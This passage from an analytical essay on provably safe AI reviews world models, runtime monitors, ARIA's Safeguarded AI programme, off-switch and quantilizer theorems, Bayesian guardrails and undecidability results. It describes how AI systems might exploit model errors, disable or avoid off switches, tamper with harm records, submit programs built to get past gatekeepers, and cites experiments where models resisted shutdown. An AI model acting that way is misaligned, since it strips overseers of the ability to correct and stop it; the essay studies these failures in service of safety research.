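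People are the hardest thing to put into such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing each person a range of possible behaviour and requiring the system to be safe whatever they do within it. This makes sense for a pedestrian, who can't run at 100 kilometres an hour, but it's unclear what limits to set on how someone might respond to a persuasive message. If the model allows any response, then any message might lead to disaster, and no message will pass verification. One reader asked Ammann how to produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

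Ammann accepts that the approach is unsuited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Electricity grids, supply chains and some kinds of research and development are better candidates. Smith made nearly the same distinction in 1985, noting that telephone companies could model connections and call volumes very well, but not what people say to each other.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument falls short because the AI only has to predict the results of one plan, whereas the verifier needs a model that holds for every plan the AI might submit. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in weights that nobody can interpret.

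Every method of making AI safe depends on some beliefs about the world. People who rely on testing assume that the future will resemble the tests. People who build a formal world model at least have to write their assumptions down, so others can look for mistakes.

### Short horizons and backup controllers

Another way to cope with an imperfect model is to limit how long a guarantee lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If someone proves in this model that a system is safe for n steps, it will really be safe throughout with a probability of at least

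(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the system makes one decision a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a modelling error each time. The formula then guarantees a probability of safety of at least 99.6% for an hour, 91.7% for a day, and only 7.5% for 30 days. The true probabilities may be much higher, because many errors do no harm. Renewing the guarantee every day helps if the operators use each day's observations to correct the model. Renewal alone does not help, because thirty daily probabilities of 91.7% multiply to the same 7.5%.

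A runtime monitor makes this kind of comparison continuously, checking incoming measurements against the model's predictions. If they disagree, it hands control to a simpler and more cautious system. In the tank, a rise of 4 degrees in one minute would show that the assumed limit was wrong, and the monitor could shut off the heater and start emergency cooling. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers modelled the soft rubber of the bat as three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. They had no proven limit on the model's error, but a monitor could have detected if the ball stopped behaving as predicted.

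Ammann also recommends the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller, such as a neural network, runs the system as long as a simpler backup controller could still bring it to safety. Suppose an AI is driving a car, and the backup can stop the car within 40 metres. If the car travels 10 metres between checks, the AI may continue while the road is clear for at least 60 metres, which leaves room for two more 10-metre steps and an emergency stop. The designers only have to show that the car can still stop, without specifying what good driving is.

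A guarantee that covers only a few seconds can still be useful. If every step leaves the backup able to rescue the system, the backup can rescue it for as long as it runs, much as the loop invariant of a binary search holds on every pass. This conclusion still depends on the model being accurate. For example, a model that assumes a vehicle can stop within 40 metres would be wrong on ice.

Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That criticism isn't quite fair, since the guarantees are conditional and a monitor checks whether those conditions hold. But it is a reasonable criticism of the name "guaranteed safe AI", which another reader of Ammann's post also thought was misleading.

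Monitors have more serious limitations. They need sensors that measure the right thing. At Thule the radar received strong echoes, as it would have in a real attack, and people doubted the alarm because of facts no radar could detect, such as Khrushchev's whereabouts. A backup controller also needs time to act and a safe state to return to. A car can stop, but nobody can recall a released virus or make people forget a message they have read.

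### DNA orders and other people's servers

DNA synthesisers show how much the difficulty depends on what one tries to prove. These machines make DNA from a sequence of letters typed into a computer. The easiest safety property to prove is that the machine never produces anything on a fixed list of known pathogens. If its software is designed to reject every order that shares a stretch of 50 letters with the list, engineers need no biology to prove that it does. They still need evidence that the machine in the laboratory matches the one described in the proof. The list can also cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, because four letters can form 4⁵⁰ sequences of length 50, about 1 followed by 30 zeros.

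A list of permitted sequences would be stricter. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had this in mind, with a biosafety board deciding what goes on the list. The proof would then show only that the machine makes nothing the board hasn't approved, and the board's judgement would replace the biological model. This is a sensible design, although researchers would have to wait for approval before making anything new. It is also more modest than the proposal in their original paper, in which an AI would design only molecules that were "provably safe for humans".

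In a more ambitious example, Dalrymple and colleagues want an AI to verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. The world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", which covers a large part of medicine. Dickson thought predicting a new virus's effects would mean simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

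Ammann replied that one can show that a virus can't infect anyone without predicting the course of an illness. It would be enough to pair each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. With 10 viral proteins and 5,000 human ones, that would take 50,000 small calculations instead of a simulation of the body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

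This is a clever use of over-approximation, but it doesn't establish that a sequence is harmless. Some viruses, including herpes simplex, use several proteins together to enter a cell, so checking one pair at a time could miss them. A gene for a poison can do harm without infecting anyone. The calculations for each pair would also need proven error limits, because a prediction that is usually right could still let a dangerous protein through. Ammann admits that the full plan is beyond current capabilities.

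Similar problems arise outside biology. Suppose an AI writes a program that exchanges messages with other computers on the internet, and its developers want to prove the program will never trigger an unknown fault in someone else's database server. They can prove the program stays within its own memory, because they have its code. To prove it can't harm the server, they need a model of the server that includes its faults, and nobody has found those faults yet.

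If the developers base their model on the server's manual, they leave out the undocumented behaviour they are worried about. If they assume instead that any message might make the server do anything, the model is sound, but they can only prove a program safe if it sends no messages. They could limit the program to kinds of message that people have already sent billions of times. That past use would be good evidence of safety, but an unusual sequence of these messages might still trigger a fault.

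Verifying the server would be easier. Its owner has the code and can try to prove that no message can make it break its rules. The model of the outside world can then be very simple, because the proof covers every possible message and nobody has to predict which ones will arrive. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly propose securing important infrastructure against AI. It is often possible to prove that a particular target can withstand attack even when it is impossible to prove that an AI will harm nothing.

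### Choosing the model's mistakes

A world model that is nearly always right may still be unsafe to use with a capable AI. Suppose a verifier approves a million possible plans for running a factory, including 100 dangerous ones that it approves because of errors in the world model. An AI that picked an approved plan at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a dangerous one.

But the AI looks for the plan that makes the most money. Suppose the safe plans earn at most £100,000 a day, while some of the dangerous ones earn £120,000 because they omit a precaution that the model wrongly represents as unnecessary. The AI will choose a dangerous plan every time, even though the model is wrong about only 0.01% of the approved plans.

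This can happen without malice if the AI is good at searching for plans and the model's mistakes make some harmful plans look attractive. In the chemical tank, a contaminant that speeds up the reaction would increase production, and the model would predict no extra heat. An AI trying to increase production might well add it. A less capable system might never think of it.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this effect for specifications as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A simple measure of harm may match human judgement in ordinary situations but fail badly once a powerful system searches for ways to satisfy it. The same reasoning applies to errors in the world model. It also undermines the calculation with (1 − ε)ⁿ, because an estimate of ε from past operation covers the actions people used to take, not the unusual ones an AI might select.

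Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proofs are necessary because a malicious AI will probably find any weakness that a proof has not excluded. That is a good reason to want proofs, but such an AI would look just as hard for anything the proof's model leaves out.

If the model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes every harmful outcome that could follow from a plan, no harmful plan will be approved, however cleverly the AI searches. With a capable AI, the model therefore has to be sound for every action available to the AI, including actions nobody has tried. A low average error is not enough.

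Another protection is to give the AI fewer solutions to choose from. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that a proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline to answer, which leaves it with one bit of influence over what happens. If 1,024 solutions would all pass, its choice among them carries ten bits. Finding the prime factors of a number meets the uniqueness requirement, since every number has only one set. Most practical work can't meet it, because there are many acceptable ways to design a drug trial or run a factory. For such work, Ammann would settle for a limit on how much choice the AI has.

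The world may also change in response to the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. A model meant to make the cars safe would then be wrong if it was based on how people drove before.

### ARIA's change of direction

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple started it, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams across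 the UK would develop methods for producing such guarantees.

ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand that November, shortly before applications for its main phase were due to close. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the abilities that ARIA had planned to fund. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for building and checking formal models.

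ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme later also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. According to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. In the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

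An ARIA funding call that closed in July 2026 sought some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to carry out "adversarial evaluation". ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The projects are meant to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use.

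The earlier work on physical applications continues until its contracts end. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and begun working with companies to develop and test products. This is useful preparation, but still some way from an AI that manages a supply chain under a proven guarantee.

ARIA's change of course leaves the boldest part of the original idea largely untested. A failure of world models was not the reason for the change, and ARIA still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices under the revised plan. Hatfield-Dodds had asked for a demonstration project and would have been happy to be proved wrong. The cybersecurity projects may provide impressive demonstrations, but mostly in an area where the model of the outside world can be simple, as with the database server.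 The programme ends in 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will fund another round of applications before then.

### Help with proofs and help with models

Dickson also predicted that AI would not make this approach workable in time. AI might soon make proofs much easier, but the greatest difficulties were in modelling the world and writing specifications. Dickson expected that major help with those would require an AI far more capable than people, and by the time one existed it would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly worried in 2023 that turning everything an AI knows into code that people can verify might take an AI as capable as the ones they wanted to control.

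AI can now help with proofs, as the machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. ARIA's 2025 decision not to pay for specialised AI models also looks sensible in hindsight. None of this refutes Dickson, who had expected AI to help prove theorems.

There is much less evidence about how much AI can help with models. AI systems can write them, and Ammann cites an early example called WorldCoder. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest missing parts, propose corrections and search for surprising consequences. Human experts would still direct the work and check the result, since an AI that wrote the whole model could introduce mistakes or deliberately leave something out.

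The main difference between proving theorems and modelling the world is how people check the AI's work. A kernel can check a proof of any length within hours or days, and almost nothing is lost when a proof fails, so an AI can try again millions of times. No program can check whether a model of human biology is true, so researchers have to compare it with observations, which may take months to collect and cover only the situations they thought to examine. AI can speed this up by reading the scientific literature and suggesting experiments, but researchers still have to wait for cells to grow.

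The models therefore matter more as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann's revised plan acknowledges that as verification expands, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to understand and check. If the proof checker's kernel is sound, nobody needs to read 13 million lines of proof, but someone still has to notice if the model omits something important.

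Whether the help will come too late depends on what people want to protect. They can verify a server or a laboratory machine whenever the tools are ready, and each one they secure makes an attack a little harder. The original plan was for every powerful AI to act only through a gatekeeper. That plan had to be in place before anyone could download a powerful AI, because a gatekeeper can't restrain an AI that people run without one.

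## Existing theorems about aligned agents and what they assume

Gatekeepers and monitors restrain an AI system from outside. Some researchers have instead tried to define agents that would need less restraint, and have proved theorems about them. Since nobody can fully specify what people want, in each theorem they prove something about a simpler formal property in place of alignment, such as letting people switch the agent off or keeping expected harm below a limit.

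### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain about U. Alignment here means leaving the final decision to the human.

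According to the theorem, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options if the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either. The proof compares two averages. A robot that waits gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, while a robot that decides alone gets the better of E[U] and 0, where E means the expected value. The first is at least as large as the second,

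E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0.

Suppose the action's utility U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth 6 − 10p. When p exceeds 0.4, this is less than 2, and the robot does better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. But the robot's obedience then depends on its estimate of p, and a very capable system might estimate that p is high for plans people don't understand.

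For their detailed calculations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) says such assumptions are usually unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

The robot also has to stay uncertain. If it is sure that U is +10, waiting is worth 10 − 10p, so it gains nothing by waiting and loses if the human might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it could disable the switch and learn U for itself before deciding, it would get the full 6 without asking the human. Designers could make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but that would make it less useful, especially if it had many actions to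 choose from.

### A robot with the wrong reward model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that uncertainty does not help if the robot is uncertain about the wrong thing. In its example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. The robot knows that θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But in 10% of games, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead, which is 2 or 54.

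The faulty robot still doesn't know θ, but the risky action looks better to it in both cases, so nothing the human tells it about θ will change its choice. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 per game. She can gain at most 2 in each of the other games, which adds at most 1.9 to her average over all games, so she loses at least 0.6 per game on average whatever she does.

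Adding an off switch makes no difference, because the faulty robot always calculates that shutting down is a mistake. This doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct. But people want an off switch mainly to guard against designers' errors, which the theorem doesn't cover.

If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. She then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. This fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a working robot shut down at once and do nothing useful. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would otherwise expect to receive, any tiny advantage in avoiding the switch makes a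 faulty robot avoid it.

Carey would prefer safety to depend on one small verified module rather than on all of the robot's beliefs and its entire reward model. Much less of the system would then have to be trusted, but a proof about the module would not show that the robot cannot bypass it.

Even a robot with the right list of possible goals may be unable to tell which one a person has. Suppose one goal has a single best action, and a second goal has two equally good ones, one of which is that same action. A person who never makes mistakes always takes the shared action under the first goal and takes it half the time under the second. If both goals seemed equally likely at first, seeing that action raises the probability of the first goal only to 2/3. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. It proposes that people choose actions that reveal their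 goals and that the robot interpret those actions accordingly, which adds another assumption about how people behave.

### Choosing from the top one per cent

An agent that always picks the action with the highest score is dangerous if the score omits something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents an alternative by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, called a "quantilizer". It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1%.

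The theorem replaces alignment with a limit on the expected harm that the score leaves out. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If it picks only from the top 1% of actions (q = 0.01), each of those actions becomes 100 times as likely as before and all others are ruled out, so expected harm can rise by at most a factor of 100. If expected harm was one in a million for the trusted distribution, it is at most one in ten thousand for the quantilizer. The proof works for every possible measure of harm, so nobody has to specify one.

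In the earlier factory example, the 100 dangerous plans among a million approved ones were the most profitable, so an AI that maximized profit always picked one of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 10,000 most profitable plans, so it picks a dangerous one 1% of the time. This is still 100 times the risk of picking at random from all the approved plans.

This bound covers a single decision. Over 10,000 decisions, each with an expected harm of up to 1/10,000, the total expected harm can reach 1. Harm from a combination of actions is a bigger problem. Suppose three actions are harmful only in one particular sequence, which the trusted distribution produces once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that makes the three choices separately can make each action 100 times as likely. Since 100 × 100 × 100 is a million, the harmful sequence may become certain.

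The quantilizer could instead choose a whole sequence at once from the best 1% of sequences, which brings the factor back to 100, but it would achieve much less. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions, and each available action earns between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. Random choices earn about 500 in total, choosing every action from the top 1% earns about 995, and choosing the whole sequence from the top 1% of sequences earns only about 524. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient method for problems with many steps, but it assumes that harms at different steps are independent, which rules out many harmful combinations.

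The guarantee is also only as good as the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of how to estimate the distribution's expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. Confirming with 95% confidence that at most one in a million actions drawn from a distribution is harmful would take about three million trials without any harm, and the testers would have to be able to recognise harm.

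*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that hidden benefits can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose half of the actions people take do 100 units of harm that the score leaves out, and the other half do 100 units of good that it also leaves out. The average hidden harm under the trusted distribution is then zero. If the harmful actions happen to score higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only those and does 100 units of harm every time. The theorem therefore has to assume a limit on how much good the score can leave out.

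Carey trained approximate quantilizers on three simple computer games. In each game, they did better than an agent trained to maximize the stated score, which found a way to score highly without doing what the designer wanted. Compared with agents that imitated human players, the quantilizers did substantially better in one game and somewhat worse in the other two, including video pinball, the only game in which the theorem offered a guarantee. The theorem describes an exact quantilizer based on the full distribution of human play, whereas the trained networks approximated one from a sample.

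### Cautious Bayesian agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines a Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to many theories about how the world works and updates these probabilities as it makes observations. The agent takes its most probable theories until they cover a set share of the total probability, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among those theories. If a mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent asks the mentor to choose instead.

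The formal property is that the agent respects precedent. For any event simple enough to describe, designers can make the agent so pessimistic that it will probably never be the first to cause that event. They don't need to know in advance which events are bad.

The proof depends on the agent's list of theories including, for each event, a pessimistic twin of the true theory. The twin makes the same predictions as the true theory until the event happens, and then predicts no reward ever again. No observation before the event can favour one over the other, so if the true theory remains reasonably probable, its twin does too. An agent that takes the twin seriously will avoid the event.

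Suppose the true theory starts with a probability of one in a thousand. With 99% confidence, its probability will never fall below one in 100,000. If the twin starts out a tenth as probable as the truth, its probability will then stay at or above one in a million. An agent whose chosen theories cover 99.9999% of the total probability will therefore always include the twin.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. But the agent will avoid harmless new events as readily as dangerous ones, and the theorem no longer covers an event once the mentor has caused it.

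The theorem also assumes that the true theory is on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the list could include every theory a computer program can express, which makes the assumption easy to believe, but nobody could calculate what such an agent would do. A shorter list would make the calculation feasible but might omit the true theory.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use similar mathematics for a guardrail that checks another agent's actions. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and an action's chance of causing harm is 0.1% under the first, 2% under the second and 50% under the third. The weighted average is about 0.8%. A cautious guardrail instead uses the highest chance of harm under any theory that is probable enough to count.

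Under the theorem, a theory counts if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the chance of harm. For 95% confidence and a starting probability of 10%, α must be below 0.5%. All three theories in the example then count, so the guardrail must treat the action as having a 50% chance of causing harm. With α at 5%, the third theory no longer counts and the figure falls to 2%, but the guarantee does not apply.

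If the true theory is a fourth one that nobody listed, the guardrail gives no protection. More data may not help, because updating favours the listed theory that best fits the observations. That theory may predict ordinary days very well but be completely wrong about a rare disaster.

The interpretations "harm has occurred" and "someone has recorded harm" predict the same data as long as the records are accurate. If an agent tampers with the records, the new data will favour the second interpretation, under which the tampering has made the harm disappear. With a small enough α, the guardrail retains both interpretations until the first failure, and can reject the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the true theory.

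Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small simulation, in which an agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times and an unusually high reward sets off an explosion. There are 1,024 possible theories, all equally probable at first, and one of them is true by design. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing unless α is below 1/1,024. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions and earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions.

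A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor with goals of its own. It proposes training the predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, and never rewarding it for what happens after people use its predictions. To cause a planned disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in many separate answers that fit together. If a plan needed 40 such errors, and each independently had an even chance of occurring, the chance of all 40 occurring would be about one in a trillion.

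The actual theorem assumes that dangerous predictors are rare and that training does not favour them. It does not assume that the errors are independent coin tosses. The second assumption is very important because a single learned bias could produce all 40 errors together. The 2026 theorem also measures safety against the conclusions an ideal reasoner would draw from the data, not against the truth. It therefore doesn't need to assume that the predictor knows every hazard, but its guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the data fail to reveal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also exclude honest mistakes and human misuse from the guarantee.

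### Five scores in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, goes back to the off switch with a more direct approach. A corrigible agent is one that accepts correction. It shuts down when asked, doesn't interfere with its off switch or try to get itself shut down, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise does its job. Nayebi's agent adds up five scores, with the largest weight on the first:

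1. waiting for human approval
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task

In the single-round version, the first score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or shutting down. Suppose the five weights are 20, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Waiting instead of acting then gains 40 points. The other four scores can change the total by at most 8 + 12 + 5 + 2 = 27, so the agent always waits. The rest of the proof makes similar comparisons for scores further down the list.

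The robot in the off-switch game waits because it expects to learn something from the human's decision, and it may stop waiting if it doubts the human's judgment. Nayebi's agent waits because waiting earns the most points, so human errors and doubts about the reward don't make it less obedient. Nayebi notes that this also avoids a problem described in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), in which the human and the robot have different information, and giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait.

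The single-round theorem is sound in outline, but much of its conclusion follows from how the scores are defined, because an agent with a large enough reward for waiting will wait. The agent's usefulness then depends on the people who approve its actions. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good, and rules this out by assuming that the overseer switches the agent off whenever its action would be worse on average than shutting down, and that being switched off does no harm on average.

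Nayebi then allows the scores to be slightly wrong, as they would be if an AI had learned them. The abstract describes this error as a mean-squared error, an average that developers can estimate by testing, but the theorem itself limits the largest error in any possible situation. If a learned total is right in 999,999 situations and wrong by 50 points in one, its mean-squared error is only 0.0025, yet that one error is more than enough to reverse the agent's preference for waiting.

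The version for many rounds has a more serious problem, because it applies only to agents that place little value on future rewards. It uses a discount factor γ, which is the value of a reward one round away relative to an immediate one. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible contribution from the task. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means γ is below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward two rounds away at less than 1/81 of an immediate one. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for agents that care more about the future, but this also increases M, so γ must stay below 1/9 whatever the weights are.

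Even for such short-sighted agents, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. With γ = 0.1, the factor that multiplies the failure bound rises from 1 for a single round to about 1.1 billion for ten. Another part of the theorem bounds the chance of gradual loss of control, where the loss is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 rounds, it shows only that the chance of the loss passing 0.9 is at most 99.6%. The guarantee of net benefit to people requires the average task score to be at least as high as the maximum possible score in every safe situation. If it equals the maximum, the permitted error is zero. The many-round theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about an agent that plans ahead and makes occasional mistakes.

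### Whether a trained system meets the assumptions

The four approaches require quite different things:

| Agent | Required of the agent | Required of people or the world |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch robot | Correct beliefs about U, and lasting uncertainty | People seldom choose wrongly |
| Quantilizer | Exact sampling from the trusted distribution | That distribution rarely does harm, and the score misses only limited benefits |
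| Cautious Bayesian agent | Correct updating over a very long list of theories | The truth is on the list |
| Nayebi's agent | Accurate scores in every situation, and little concern for the future | Overseers stop harmful actions, and shutting down is safe |

Nobody has shown that a large trained AI system meets any of these sets of assumptions. A language model has no labelled place where it stores a probability for U or a list of theories, and current verifiers could not check such properties in a network of that size. Bengio and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which current models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished tasks. These experiments show that ordinary training does not reliably produce the behaviour the off-switch theorem describes. They don't refute the theorem, because nobody had built the models to meet its assumptions.

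The more recent proposals also depend on parts that don't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues' predictor needs a system that rewrites ordinary text to separate facts from claims people have made, and their 2026 paper gives requirements for this system but no finished method. The proposal's ban on rewarding consequences would exclude much of the reinforcement learning that companies now use. Nayebi suggests ways to approximate all five scores in a language model, such as measuring truthfulness by checking the model's statements against retrieved documents, but nobody has shown that the errors in these approximations stay small in every situation.

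The quantilizer comes closest to something people could use today. How to train one is an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, but an ordinary program can provide a similar guarantee without any training. It draws 100 proposals from a trusted source and picks the one with the highest score. It can pick a proposal only if it has drawn it, so no proposal is more than 100 times as likely to be picked as it would be in a single draw. Engineers could verify this program with existing methods. But if the source is a language model, they would still have to test how often its proposals are harmful, because the theorem limits only how much the selection can increase that rate.

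## What logic rules out

Each of these theorems covers one kind of agent, defined in advance. Mathematical logic shows that there can be no general verifier, a program that could examine any AI system and correctly report whether it is aligned. Some researchers go too far in concluding that nobody can verify alignment at all. Steve Omohundro also goes too far when he uses another theorem of logic to argue that every safe system has a proof of safety.

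### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Suppose a checker could do this. One could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop forever. The checker would be wrong about this program either way.

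In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on the output a program gives for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property correctly for every program. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will never output a launch code. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, which is a property of its text and can be checked by counting.

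The proof is a reduction, which means it shows that a solution to this problem would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could decide whether any program has property P. Assume that a program that loops forever on every input lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works for the property of lacking P.) Choose a program G that has P. To find out whether some program M stops on input w, build a new program N that takes an input x and does the following:

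1. Run M on w.
2. If M stops, run G on x and return the result.

If M stops on w, N gives the same outputs as G, so it has P. If M never stops on w, N never reaches the second step, so it runs forever on every input and lacks P. The checker's answer about N would therefore reveal whether M stops on w, which no program can determine in every case.

### Every program and particular programs

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; final journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They replace G with an instruction that harms people, so N does harm exactly when M stops. A procedure that could determine whether any given program will harm people would therefore solve the halting problem. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, with the state of the world as input, and conclude that no procedure can contain such a system. They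 acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, but think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against problems like epidemics and climate change.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, show that even with a perfect specification, no verifier could correctly decide whether every possible AI model is aligned. They assume that people have written a "judge", a program that correctly determines whether an output is acceptable, and that a verifier must determine whether a model's outputs will always satisfy it. But someone could make the verifier's verdict wrong by building a model that runs the verifier on its own code, then gives a bad output if the verdict is "aligned" and only good ones if the verdict is "misaligned".

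These arguments show that no single procedure is right about every program, but they don't show that any particular program is impossible to verify. The seL4 microkernel, for instance, has a proof. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues gave the example of the "busy beaver" problem, which asks which of the simple machines of a given size writes the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can solve it for every size, and when they wrote, about 40 five-state machines had still not been proved to run forever. But in 2024 a group of volunteers settled the five-state case and checked the proof in Rocq.

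The conclusion about containment also depends on a strict definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable only if some procedure blocks it whenever it would do harm, and only then. A procedure that also blocked some harmless actions would keep people safe but would not count. The ability to run any program also does not make a system dangerous. seL4 runs whatever programs its users load, and its integrity theorem covers all of them, because no program can alter memory it lacks permission to write to.

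In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out what a gatekeeper can confirm about a program from its code. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, there is no such number. If a rule forbids opening the safe and the program ever opens it, anyone watching will see the violation. But even if the program has run for a million steps without opening the safe, it might open it on the next. In general, a gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation of a rule against some action, but no method can confirm every case of compliance. For a rule that every request must eventually get an answer, no method can do either.

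A time limit makes all these questions decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program until time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take almost the full time on some programs. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are mostly deliberately constructed. This is more reassuring for people who check ordinary software than for anyone who expects an AI to submit programs designed to get past the gatekeeper.

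### Building only what one can prove

Despite their theorem, Melo and colleagues propose a way to build systems that are provably aligned. Designers would start with a finite set of components proven to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. This produces infinitely many systems, each with a proof of alignment. Many aligned systems will be left out, but designers don't need to build those.

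The method works well for ensuring that a system always stops. A layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always finishes, and so does any finite stack of layers. Safety is harder to preserve. Suppose a dose must not exceed 5 milligrams, and each of two modules can add up to 3. Each module obeys the limit on its own, but a system that runs both can give 6.

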